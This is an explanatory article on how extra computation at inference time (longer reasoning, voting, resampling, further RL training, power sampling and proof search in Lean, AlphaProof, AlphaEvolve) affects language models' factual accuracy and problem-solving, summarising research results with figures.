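Suppose someone asks a model for the street number of an old fire station in a small town, on a street numbered from 1 to 200. The model has no search tool. If its training text contained nothing about the address, its guesses have no connection with the true number. If the address appeared once or twice, training may have left a faint trace. Say the model then gives the right number on 10% of attempts and spreads its other answers evenly over the remaining 199 numbers:

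| | No trace of the address | Faint trace |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt is right | 0.5% | 10% |
| At least one of 100 attempts is right | 39% | over 99.9% |
| A vote among 100 attempts is right | 0.5% | 99% |

If the model holds no trace of the fact, more samples raise coverage only through guessing. A real model would probably favour some numbers. If it favours 12, a vote among its answers will return 12, which is no more likely to be right than any other number. Longer reasoning might add an explanation for 12, but the explanation would have no connection with the truth either.

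When the model has a faint memory of an address, voting across several attempts works well. Reasoning may also help by bringing up related facts that make the right number more likely on each attempt. It can also produce an address that appeared nowhere in the training text. If the model knows that the library is number 45, that the fire station is the next building up, and that this side of the street has only odd numbers, it can work out that the fire station is number 47.

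Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, give this limit a mathematical form. Suppose the right answer is equally likely to be any of *m* possibilities, and the trained model contains *I* bits of information about it. Sampling, voting and longer reasoning all process the model's own output, so the final answer can't contain more than *I* bits about the truth either. A standard result called Fano's inequality then gives

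$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{I+1}{\log_2 m}$$

With 200 possible house numbers, a model needs at least 2.8 bits of information about the address to be right half the time. The bound is loose when the model has almost no information. At *I* = 0 it allows 13% accuracy, although blind guessing achieves 0.5%. The bound also doesn't show how much computation a model needs to use the information it has. Zhao and colleagues therefore call a question *information-limited* if the model contains too little information about the answer, and *compute-limited* if it contains enough but fails to use it.

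Many factual errors are of the second kind. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes questions with a right and a wrong candidate answer, and separate tests of the two facts needed to choose between them. One version of Claude knew both facts for 76% of the questions but answered 19% of those wrongly. These mistakes made up 61% of its errors.

### More reasoning, more wrong answers

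Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, without access to search. They used 800 questions from SimpleQA, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010, and 600 from FACTS Parametric, which reflects what people commonly want to know. They also used the 824 questions in FRAMES, which often require combining facts, for instance to name the Pink Floyd album released the year Picasso died.

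The researchers lengthened the reasoning in whatever way each model allowed. Some models had low, medium and high effort settings, and others accepted a budget of 256 to 4,096 tokens. For the rest, they added the word "Wait" up to 12 times when the model was about to stop. The prompt told most models to answer only if sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 received different prompts because they declined over 80% of the questions with this one.

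For most models, accuracy barely changed. OpenAI's o4-mini used over eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy was almost the same on all three benchmarks. GPT-5 gained a few points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, but nothing more at high effort. The two Gemini models gained over six points on SimpleQA when their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, largely because they often could not finish their reasoning within the smaller budget. Doubling the larger budget brought no further gain.

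Wrong answers often became more common with longer reasoning. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, over 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. The main reason is that the models declined fewer questions. Of gpt-oss-20b's new wrong answers on SimpleQA, 95% were to questions it had declined at low effort. Two models gave fewer wrong answers with longer reasoning, but mostly because they declined more often.

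In one case, gpt-oss-20b's reasoning went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", supported by details it had made up. Zhao and colleagues see this as a form of confirmation bias. They also report that the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% at high effort. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reasoning was over eight times longer at high effort, so the 17% point probably came later in tokens.

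The increase in errors does not appear in every test. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests how models respond when they have no knowledge to draw on, found that gpt-oss-20b made up fewer answers at medium effort than at low effort. But at medium and high effort the model often ran out of tokens, which may have hidden some errors.

Voting had a different effect. With 15 attempts per question, accuracy hardly changed for most of the five models tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained the most, four points on SimpleQA. But all five gave fewer wrong answers, mainly because the vote more often ended in no answer. GPT-5 mini's rate of wrong answers fell by eight points. When a model doesn't know a fact, its guesses may differ from one attempt to the next, so "I don't know" can become the most common response.

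### The first few hundred tokens

These results compare shorter reasoning with longer reasoning. Zhao and colleagues also compared short reasoning with none, and on SimpleQA the difference was sometimes large:

| Model | Right, no reasoning | Right, short reasoning | Wrong, no reasoning | Wrong, short reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 24.5% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% | 22.1% | 82.4% | 40.6% |
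| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 29.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 37.5% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 3.3% | 77.1% | 30.0% |

The short reasoning averaged between about 190 and 620 tokens. It doubled the accuracy of GPT-5 but did not improve that of Qwen3-8B, which probably lacked most of the facts.

Two studies from 2026 explain why so little reasoning can help so much. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer appears and had it either continue the text or answer a question about the fact. They then asked for the fact without this context.

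By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall about a quarter to a third without reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but could not recall directly, compared with 5–20% of those they had not stored. The gap between storage and recall is partly a matter of definition, because a fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if it answered all four differently worded questions correctly. The difference in recovery rates is stronger evidence that reasoning mostly retrieves facts the model has already stored.

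To study how this retrieval works, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Even this meaningless text raised accuracy on a corrected version of SimpleQA from 20.6% to 26.2%, presumably because the extra tokens gave the network more computation before it answered. The benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,048 tokens, then declined.

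Related facts helped as well. Without reasoning, the model named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right. It also answered correctly with reasoning turned off when the researchers supplied the facts from that list without the answer.

Reasoning that contains false facts is less reliable. On the same benchmark, 41% of attempts whose intermediate facts were all correct ended in the right answer, compared with 26% of those with at least one false fact. Part of this gap arises because models both state more false facts and give more wrong answers on harder questions, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. Using only attempts with correct intermediate facts would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. But checking the facts required a web search, so this gain does not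 come from the model alone.

Models do not necessarily use reasoning well to recall facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), adding "think step by step" to the prompt raised gpt-oss-20b's recall by just over one point on two sets of trivia-style questions. The same instruction lowered accuracy on MATH for three models.

### Rare facts

The gains are much smaller for facts that few texts mention. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, with each question asked eight times in Arabic and eight times in English. A fact counted as known if at least 75% of the answers were right and unknown if fewer than 25% were. Depending on the model and language, 67–93% of the facts were unknown. Reasoning raised the share of known facts for Google's Gemma-4-12B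 from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English.

Different models mostly lacked the same facts, which suggests gaps in the web text they all learn from. Two of the models wrote about twice as much reasoning for unknown facts as for known ones. Aijaz and colleagues report that at least 98.8% of the reasoning tokens for unknown facts led to wrong answers, but this is largely because a fact counted as unknown only when most answers were wrong.

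Some of the unknown facts may still be stored but hard to recall. A model with a 10% success rate on such facts, as in the fire station example, would fail all eight attempts on 43% of them.

A model may also recognise a correct answer that it can't produce. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to judge proposed answers before they could give the answers themselves. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar gap on real facts such as old basketball scores. Given this gap, a model could in principle pick the right answer from its own attempts. Relying on the model's judgement becomes risky when facts change, because after further training replaced an old answer with a new one, the models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both as correct.

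### When the model can look things up

A search engine or database removes the information limit, because each query can bring in text that depends on the true answer. The model doesn't need to have stored the fire station's address if it can find a page that gives it. More computation then allows more searches and more careful reading of the results, so the gain comes from both the model and the search tool.

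Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which asks for obscure facts that satisfy several conditions. With a search tool, more computation raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using almost 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged, while wrong answers rose by more than ten percentage points.

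Searching can also bring in misleading text. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant or misleading material to the prompts of 11 benchmarks. On one benchmark that requires combining several documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 84% to 81% with a random document added, but to 33% with a passage written to resemble useful evidence. Tools improved models' results on the original prompts but worsened them on the altered ones.

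### Right without reasoning, wrong with it

Irrelevant text can cause errors even when the prompt contains everything the model needs to answer a simple question. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which models do worse as they reason for longer. In one, the user has an apple and an orange, and the model has to count the fruits. The correct answer is always two, but the prompt also contains irrelevant probabilities or Python code.

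Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right without reasoning. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to 85–90% when the distractions were mathematical and to about 80% when they were code. Its reasoning started with the simple answer but kept returning to the irrelevant numbers to try to use them. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and it rose on the code version when the researchers told the model to reason for longer.

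The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. They either asked for more or less reasoning, or sampled five answers to each question without mentioning length and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. The second method produced the most dramatic result. On prompts with five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its reasoning got longer. But a confused model may both write more and answer wrongly, so the length need not have caused the errors. R1 showed no such drop when the researchers asked for more reasoning. Opus 4 did get worse when asked for more, which is better evidence that longer reasoning did the harm.

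Familiar wording caused a related error. One question stated that in a room of *n* people there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there are. Models often started solving the well-known birthday problem instead of answering "one". Adding unrelated puzzles made o3 more accurate, apparently because they made the famous problem harder to recognise.

Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Study time had the strongest correlation with grades, at 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress. Showing it 8 or 16 students with their grades largely corrected this. On logic puzzles with many interlocking clues, longer answers were less accurate when models chose their own length, but results were mixed when the researchers set the length.

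Errors like these need a different remedy from errors caused by missing facts. A model that lacks an address will get it wrong with or without reasoning until someone supplies it. On the fruit question, Opus 4 already had the information and could use it, so less reasoning or a cleaner prompt would be enough. Turning reasoning off is therefore a useful test, because if the answers improve, the fault lies in how the model reasons.

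Longer reasoning does not generally do this kind of harm. Gema and colleagues designed their own tasks to expose failures, and they found that models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic benchmarks, including GSM8K. The newest models they tested were Claude Opus 4 and o3, both from 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with the strongest models of 2026. The closest later evidence suggests that the effect depends on the model. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) describes a test in which reference text contains instructions that the model should ignore. Reasoning made Qwen3 models with up to about 32 billion weights worse at ignoring them, while some larger models improved.

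## Does further training add abilities that sampling could not find?

Most of the methods so far leave the model's weights unchanged. Further training changes them, so it could give a model abilities that no practical number of attempts by the old model would reveal. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 get much of their skill from *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The model makes a group of attempts at a problem, a program checks each answer, and an update to the weights makes correct attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely. In GRPO, a common version, each attempt is weighted by its reward (1 or 0) minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in eight is right, it gets a weight of +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If all eight are wrong, they all get zero, so the model learns nothing directly from that problem. When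 the model solves a problem only once in a thousand attempts, over 99% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. The model can still get better at such a problem through what it learns from other problems.

### Where the curves cross

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this kind of training. The mathematics tests used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Before the further training, these were *base models*, which had only learned to predict text. The main trained versions were trained on problems from GSM8K and MATH. Each model made 128 to 1,024 attempts per problem on six benchmarks.

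The trained models did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model had about 9 points more coverage than its trained version at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in questions about images.

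More training raised single-attempt accuracy but reduced coverage. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 821 competition problems that it had not seen in training:

| Training steps | Single-attempt accuracy | Coverage at 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base model did not always have the highest coverage at 256 attempts. On MATH-500, its coverage was 96.2%, and each of the six versions trained with a different algorithm had slightly higher coverage.

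Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found a similar crossing with newer Qwen3 models, on 120 AIME problems:

| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3% | 20.8% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 19.8% | 29.6% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8% | 27.3% | 38.6% | 50.2% | 58.1% | 68.3% |
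| Qwen3-8B, trained | 28.3% | 42.6% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 60.6% | 66.8% |

### Did training only sharpen the model?

Yue and colleagues conclude that training added no new reasoning. In their view, it only *sharpened* the model, raising the probability of solutions that sampling could already reach while other solutions became too rare to find. This conclusion holds only if the trained model solves no problems that the base model can't, the base model's successes are more than luck, and the base model might plausibly have written the trained model's solutions.

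Coverage curves alone can't show that the trained model solves nothing new, because they combine gains and losses. Take four invented problems:

| Problem | Base model's success rate | Trained model's success rate | Base coverage at 256 | Trained coverage at 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| B | 1% | 0.01% | 92% | 3% |
| C | 1% | 0.01% | 92% | 3% |
| D | 0.001% | 20% | 0.3% | over 99.9% |
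| **Average** | 1% | 28% | 71% | 51% |

The base model outperforms the trained model at 256 attempts, but training has cut the number of attempts needed to solve problem D from about 100,000 to five.

Yue and colleagues therefore also compared the models problem by problem. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, a trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved all but one of those. This comparison is better evidence than the curves, but it covers few problems.

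With 1,024 attempts per problem, lucky guesses are a serious concern on the AIME, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare successes, as Brown and colleagues had done for grade-school problems. On AIME problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, it had at least one valid solution for five of the six they could classify. The trained model had at least one valid solution for four of six problems.

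*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* describes a larger check, which compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version given further training and counted an attempt only if a language model judge also approved the reasoning. By this measure, the further-trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 problems are the better test because they appeared after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and another contest set, AMC23, and further training brought no improvement on Minerva.

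The judge is the weak point, because Taşaltı and colleagues found that such judges rarely notice an altered number in the middle of a solution. Lucky answers also can't explain the programming results, because a guessed program almost never passes its tests. The paper proves that rewarding right answers favours sound reasoning, as long as sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does. But the proof concerns reasoning the model has already sampled, so it is compatible with sharpening.

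Yue and colleagues tested whether the base model might have written the trained model's solutions by measuring the probability it assigned to each token. On average, the tokens were as probable as those in the base model's own more typical answers. This test used only two problems, and an average can hide a crucial token that the base model would rarely produce. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens and the base model would produce one crucial token only once in 10,000 times. That token raises perplexity, the measure they used, by less than 1%, but it makes the base model 10,000 times less likely to solve the problem that way.

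No finite number of attempts can show that an ability was absent before training. By the 3/*n* rule, 256 failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.2%. If training raises a problem's success rate from 0.2% to 2%, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts goes from 40% to over 99%, which can look like a new ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge the opposite difficulty, that random tokens would eventually solve anything, but reply that their base models succeeded within a practical number of attempts. Their results therefore support only the claim that, with a few hundred attempts and a checker, these base models could solve most of what their trained versions could.

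### Training that reaches further

The experiments also don't show what longer or better-planned training could do. *ProRL* (2025) reports new patterns of reasoning after prolonged training, but also some loss of coverage. It suggests that earlier experiments trained models on only one subject and stopped before the models had explored much.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, worked on the problems that teach nothing because every attempt fails. Their method repeats three steps three times:

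1. The model makes up to 256 attempts at each training problem, which shows how hard each one is for that model.
2. A teacher model writes worked solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that the model solves rarely or never, and the model trains on these solutions.
3. The model then does ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty.

This method raised average coverage at 256 attempts by 9.8 points over the starting models, across five models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. There were 538 cases in which a starting model failed a test problem on all 256 attempts, and the new version solved the problem in 226 of them. The new version also failed in 38 cases where the starting model had succeeded.

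Some of the starting scores look too low, however. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights had only 73.6% coverage on MATH-500, and the curriculum raised this to 88.0%. In Bay and Yearick's log, a Llama model with about a billion weights reached 88% on 500 MATH problems with the same number of attempts. Perhaps the larger model's answers were cut short, or the grader couldn't read them. Training that fixed such faults would raise coverage without improving the reasoning. The larger model accounts for 90 of the 226 newly solved cases. The count for one Qwen model is also inconsistent, with 86 problems unsolved at the start by one tally but about 53 according to its coverage scores.

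The teacher's solutions also give the model help from outside. Yue and colleagues had already found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions had higher coverage than its base model at every number of attempts. Coverage can therefore show that training has widened the range of problems a model can solve, at least when a stronger model supplies the reasoning. Cai and colleagues did not test the worked solutions without the reinforcement learning, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

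Controlled experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) tested models on combining facts from memory with facts from the prompt. When the starting model had already learned to use each kind of fact separately, the trained model still outperformed it at up to 512 attempts. When it had not, the starting model caught up within 32 attempts. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that a model can fail to learn even very simple combinations through such training if the base model is poor, because correct early steps too rarely lead to a correct final answer.

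Inventing a new strategy seems harder. *OMEGA* (2025) describes maths problems that test single skills, combinations of skills, and new strategies. Training raised accuracy on one of the single skills, which involved rotated polygons, by nearly 70 percentage points from 13%. Accuracy on problems that required a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings.

### Better reasoning from the old weights

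If training mostly sharpens a model, a different way of sampling should be able to do the same without changing the weights. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with *power sampling*. If the model gives a complete text $x$ the probability $p(x)$, power sampling aims to choose it with a probability proportional to

$$p(x)^{\alpha}$$

They used α = 4, so a text that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

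Lowering the temperature also favours probable text, but it does so one token at a time, without accounting for what follows. Suppose an answer can start with A or B. A leads to one complete answer, with a probability of 40%. B leads to three, each with a probability of 20%. At a temperature of one quarter, the model starts with B 84% of the time, because B's answers have a total probability of 60%. Power sampling with α = 4 starts with A 84% of the time, because A leads to the single most probable answer.

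Calculating these probabilities exactly would require going through every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate them. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. A program picks a random point in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it. The program then keeps either the old or the new version, using a random rule that favours the more probable text. It does this ten times before the model adds another block. No checker or scorer takes part. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had these results:

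| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on MATH | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to the model given further training in mathematics and beat it at programming, which that model had not been trained on. It also kept the base model's coverage on MATH-500 over many attempts. But low temperature alone, which takes no extra computation, accounted for 19 of the 25 points that power sampling gained on MATH-500.

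Power sampling generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for answers of 679 tokens, and with the same block size this multiple grows to about 85 at 6,500 tokens. *Power-SMC* (2026) presents a method that targets the same probabilities but builds several texts in parallel, and runs 7 to 40 times faster with similar accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues got much weaker results from the original method. On MATH-500, it gained 2 to 4 points over ordinary sampling with three base models, or 18–27% of what reinforcement learning gained. It brought no consistent gain on the AIME. With longer answers, the share that never reached a final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and more answers ended in repetition. The gains were smaller partly because their ordinary sampling already used a temperature of 0.6. Their trained models were also further ahead.

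The researchers then looked for what training had added. At each token, they compared the first choices of the 4-billion-weight base model and its trained version. Where these differed, at about 4% of positions, they used the trained model's token, and the base model wrote the rest. This raised accuracy on the AIME from 10.0% to 18.4%, almost the trained model's 19.3%. Just making the base model start each answer with "Alright", as the trained model does, raised accuracy to 13.2%. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered it to 4.5%, although the trained model often writes that word. The trained model's choice of token mattered as well as the position. When they kept the "Alright" opening but used the base model's first choice wherever the two models differed, accuracy was only 14.7%.

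The mixed model also had higher coverage at 256 attempts, 67.5% compared with 61.4% for the trained model. The trained model's choices are therefore more useful than its own coverage suggests. Both models had the same number of attempts, but the mixed model runs two networks for every token.

### Conventional models with many attempts

Users usually choose between finished products, which may differ in much more than one round of training. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, Microsoft Research, 2025) compared o1, an early reasoning model, with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was given up to 256 attempts and an exact checker. One task was the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. On 100 easy problems, GPT-4o's score rose from 42% to 95%, close to o1's. On 100 hard problems, the extra attempts did not significantly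 improve GPT-4o's score.

A user could get the same 95% without an exact checker by choosing the shortest valid route among the attempts. If the shortest possible route is among them, the user will have chosen it.

On other tasks, they compared the share of problems that conventional models solved at least once in five attempts with the average single-attempt accuracy of reasoning models. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. GPT-4o solved 13% of these problems on average and 35% at least once in five attempts, while o3-mini averaged 96%. The scores on GPQA were much closer, at 74% for GPT-4o with five attempts and 78% for o3-mini. This is not evidence that sampling can replace training, because GPQA questions have four options and five blind guesses would include the right one 76% of the time.

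Differences in setup add to the gap. GPT-4o could write at most 4,096 tokens per answer, while DeepSeek-R1, one of the reasoning models, could write up to 65,536.

### What it costs to imitate training

Where training mainly sharpens abilities the base model already has, the results of Zhang and colleagues show roughly how much extra computation the base model needs to match it. On the AIME, the 4-billion-weight base model needed about four attempts with an exact checker to match one attempt by the trained model. Its answers were half as long, so this took about twice as many tokens. Without a checker, a vote among 16 of its attempts used eight times as many tokens as one attempt by the trained model, but was right on only 16.7% of the problems, compared with the trained model's 19.3%.

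Matching the trained model takes far more computation on problems where training has extended what the model can do. On the invented problem D, the base model would need 20,000 times as many attempts per success as the trained model, as well as a checker to identify the successful attempt. Voting and power sampling would not help, because both favour what the base model already tends to write.

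## Search with an exact checker: formal proofs and program discovery

A correct answer that a model produces once in 100,000 attempts is useless unless something can pick it out. In mathematics, that can be a *proof assistant*, a program that reads a theorem and its proof in a formal language and checks whether the proof is valid. Lean is a leading proof assistant, and the MiniF2F-MATH problems in Brown and colleagues' experiment are written in its language.

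### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean proof starts with one *goal*, the statement to prove. The author gives an instruction called a *tactic*, such as "use induction on *n*". Lean either reports an error or replaces the goal with what is left to prove, which may be several new goals or none. The proof is complete when no goals are left.

Take the statement that 0 + *n* = *n* for every natural number *n*. Lean defines addition by two rules: *a* + 0 is *a*, and *a* + (*k* + 1) is (*a* + *k*) + 1. Neither rule applies directly to 0 + *n*, because *n* could be anything, so a tactic that just computes both sides fails. Induction succeeds and leaves two goals:

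1. Show that 0 + 0 = 0. The first rule gives this immediately.
2. Assume that 0 + *k* = *k* and show that 0 + (*k* + 1) = *k* + 1. The second rule turns the left side into (0 + *k*) + 1, and the assumption turns that into *k* + 1.

The tactics also build a complete proof in a more basic language. A small program called the kernel checks this proof step by step against the stated theorem, as *Eureka* (2026) explains. The check is the same whether a mathematician wrote the tactics or a language model guessed them at random.

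This removes the ceiling that imperfect tests put on resampling. However rarely the model succeeds, the user can return the first proof that passes.

Without an exact checker, people have to check candidate solutions themselves. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a DeepMind project on the Erdős problems, a collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Graders marked 200 candidate solutions and found only 6.5% "meaningfully correct", or about one in 15.

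Lean can also check a proof while the model is still writing it. If Lean rejects a tactic, no valid proof can use it at that point, so a search can safely discard it, which was not always true of options GPT-4 rejected in the crossword search. But Lean accepts any valid tactic, even one that brings the proof no closer to completion. In one run of the small prover built in *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026), 18% of the otherwise valid tactics only led back to a goal the proof had already passed through.

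### AlphaProof at the 2024 olympiad

A prover therefore needs its own estimate of which goals are promising. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), gets this estimate in much the same way as DeepMind's programs for chess and Go. Its network proposes tactics for a goal and predicts how many further steps the proof will need. Kripner and Straka's prover closely follows AlphaProof's search:

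1. The search tree starts with the theorem as its only goal.
2. A form of Monte Carlo tree search selects a goal to work on.
3. The network proposes several tactics for that goal. Lean runs them immediately, and the program discards those that fail.
4. The network estimates how long a proof of each new goal would be, and the program updates its values along the path.

A proof search has two advantages over a game of Go. A Go program has to commit to a move, while a prover can return to any goal and try new tactics there. A prover can also work on separate goals independently. Suppose a theorem splits into two goals, and the model has a 1% chance of proving each one per attempt. Proving both in the same attempt would take 10,000 attempts on average. If the prover keeps the first proof while it looks for the second, it needs about 100 attempts at each.

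To train AlphaProof, a version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million ordinary maths problems into Lean. The resulting set had 80 million problems, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, so even a mistranslated problem could serve as practice. Every proof that Lean accepted became training data. DeepSeek could not get this cycle of search and learning to work on ordinary text.

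At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A second system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one point below the gold-medal threshold. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Contestants had nine hours in total. The systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days for the others. The quick one was probably the geometry problem, since AlphaGeometry 2 solved it in 19 seconds.

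AlphaProof was also training during those days. It generated variations of the contest problems, tried to prove them, and updated its network with the proofs it found until it could solve the original. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* calls this *test-time reinforcement learning*. It is in effect a new training run for a single problem, using the target and its variants instead of the 80 million general problems. It can help when ordinary search finds nothing, because by proving easier variants the network may learn tactics that the target also needs.

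The weights therefore changed during the contest, so AlphaProof's 21 points are not evidence of what a fixed model can do with more search. Neither is its later score on PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from the Putnam competition for university students. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) lists AlphaProof at 56.1%, with 500 TPU-days per problem, or the computation that 500 of Google's AI chips provide in a day. That computation included training on variants of each problem.

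### Search without further training

Other provers give a better idea of how much search adds by itself. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces the PutnamBench leaderboard from January 2026, on which Aleph Prover, from the company Logical Intelligence, appears with three spending limits:

| Limit per problem | Problems solved | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 500 (74%) | $23 |
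| $400 | 637 (95%) | $54 |
| $1,400 | 668 (99%) | $68 |

If these entries differed only in their spending limit, raising it let the system solve another quarter of the benchmark. Because Lean checks the proofs, the user gets a correct proof for each of those additional problems. The average costs may leave out failures, though. If the 172 failures at the lowest limit had each used the full $100, they alone would have brought the average to $25.60.

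*Seed-Prover 1.5*, which describes a ByteDance prover, reports that its solve rate on PutnamBench rose by roughly the same amount each time the search budget grew by a given factor. *OProver* (2026) also reports steady gains on PutnamBench, but its gains shrank quickly on easier benchmarks where the prover already did well. Both results fit the explanation that the shape of a coverage curve depends on how difficulty is spread across the problems.

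Better models have since made this search much cheaper. By November 2026, the service that *Eureka* describes had solved at least 99% of PutnamBench with an openly available model, at a cost of $0.17 per problem, including failed attempts. That is about 400 times less than Aleph Prover's average cost at its highest limit. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions that such scores are not a controlled ranking, because Lean versions, budgets and rules for retrying differ. Still, those differences can't easily explain a 400-fold drop in cost within a year.

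### AlphaEvolve and one saved multiplication

Lean only accepts or rejects a proof, but many problems also have a measure of how good a solution is, such as the length of a route or the speed of a program. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that uses such a measure to improve programs step by step. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an *evaluator*, which runs any proposed program and, unlike a scorer, measures the result directly.

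The method is a form of *evolutionary search*. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its two parts as a generator and an evaluator. The generator is a language model that takes some of the better programs found so far and changes them. The evaluator scores the new versions, and the best ones become starting points for later changes.

In one of its first discoveries, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices (square tables) of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, according to Google DeepMind (2025). The textbook method takes 64, because the product has 16 entries and each requires four multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method for 2-by-2 matrices that takes seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying it twice multiplies 4-by-4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49.

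The language model did not write out these 48 multiplications. It improved a program that looked for such methods numerically, by adjusting a large set of numbers until the errors disappeared:

1. The model read the current search program and proposed changes to its code.
2. The evaluator ran the new version to see how good a multiplication method it could find.
3. Versions that did well joined the pool from which the model drew its next starting points.

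The successful version took 15 rounds of changes to how the program chose its starting numbers, how it measured and reduced errors, and which settings it tried. Anyone can check the result exactly by expanding the 48 products and confirming that they combine into the right 16 entries. Strassen's method needs 49 multiplications, one more than the new method. When each method is applied repeatedly to 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, the saving grows to about 10%.

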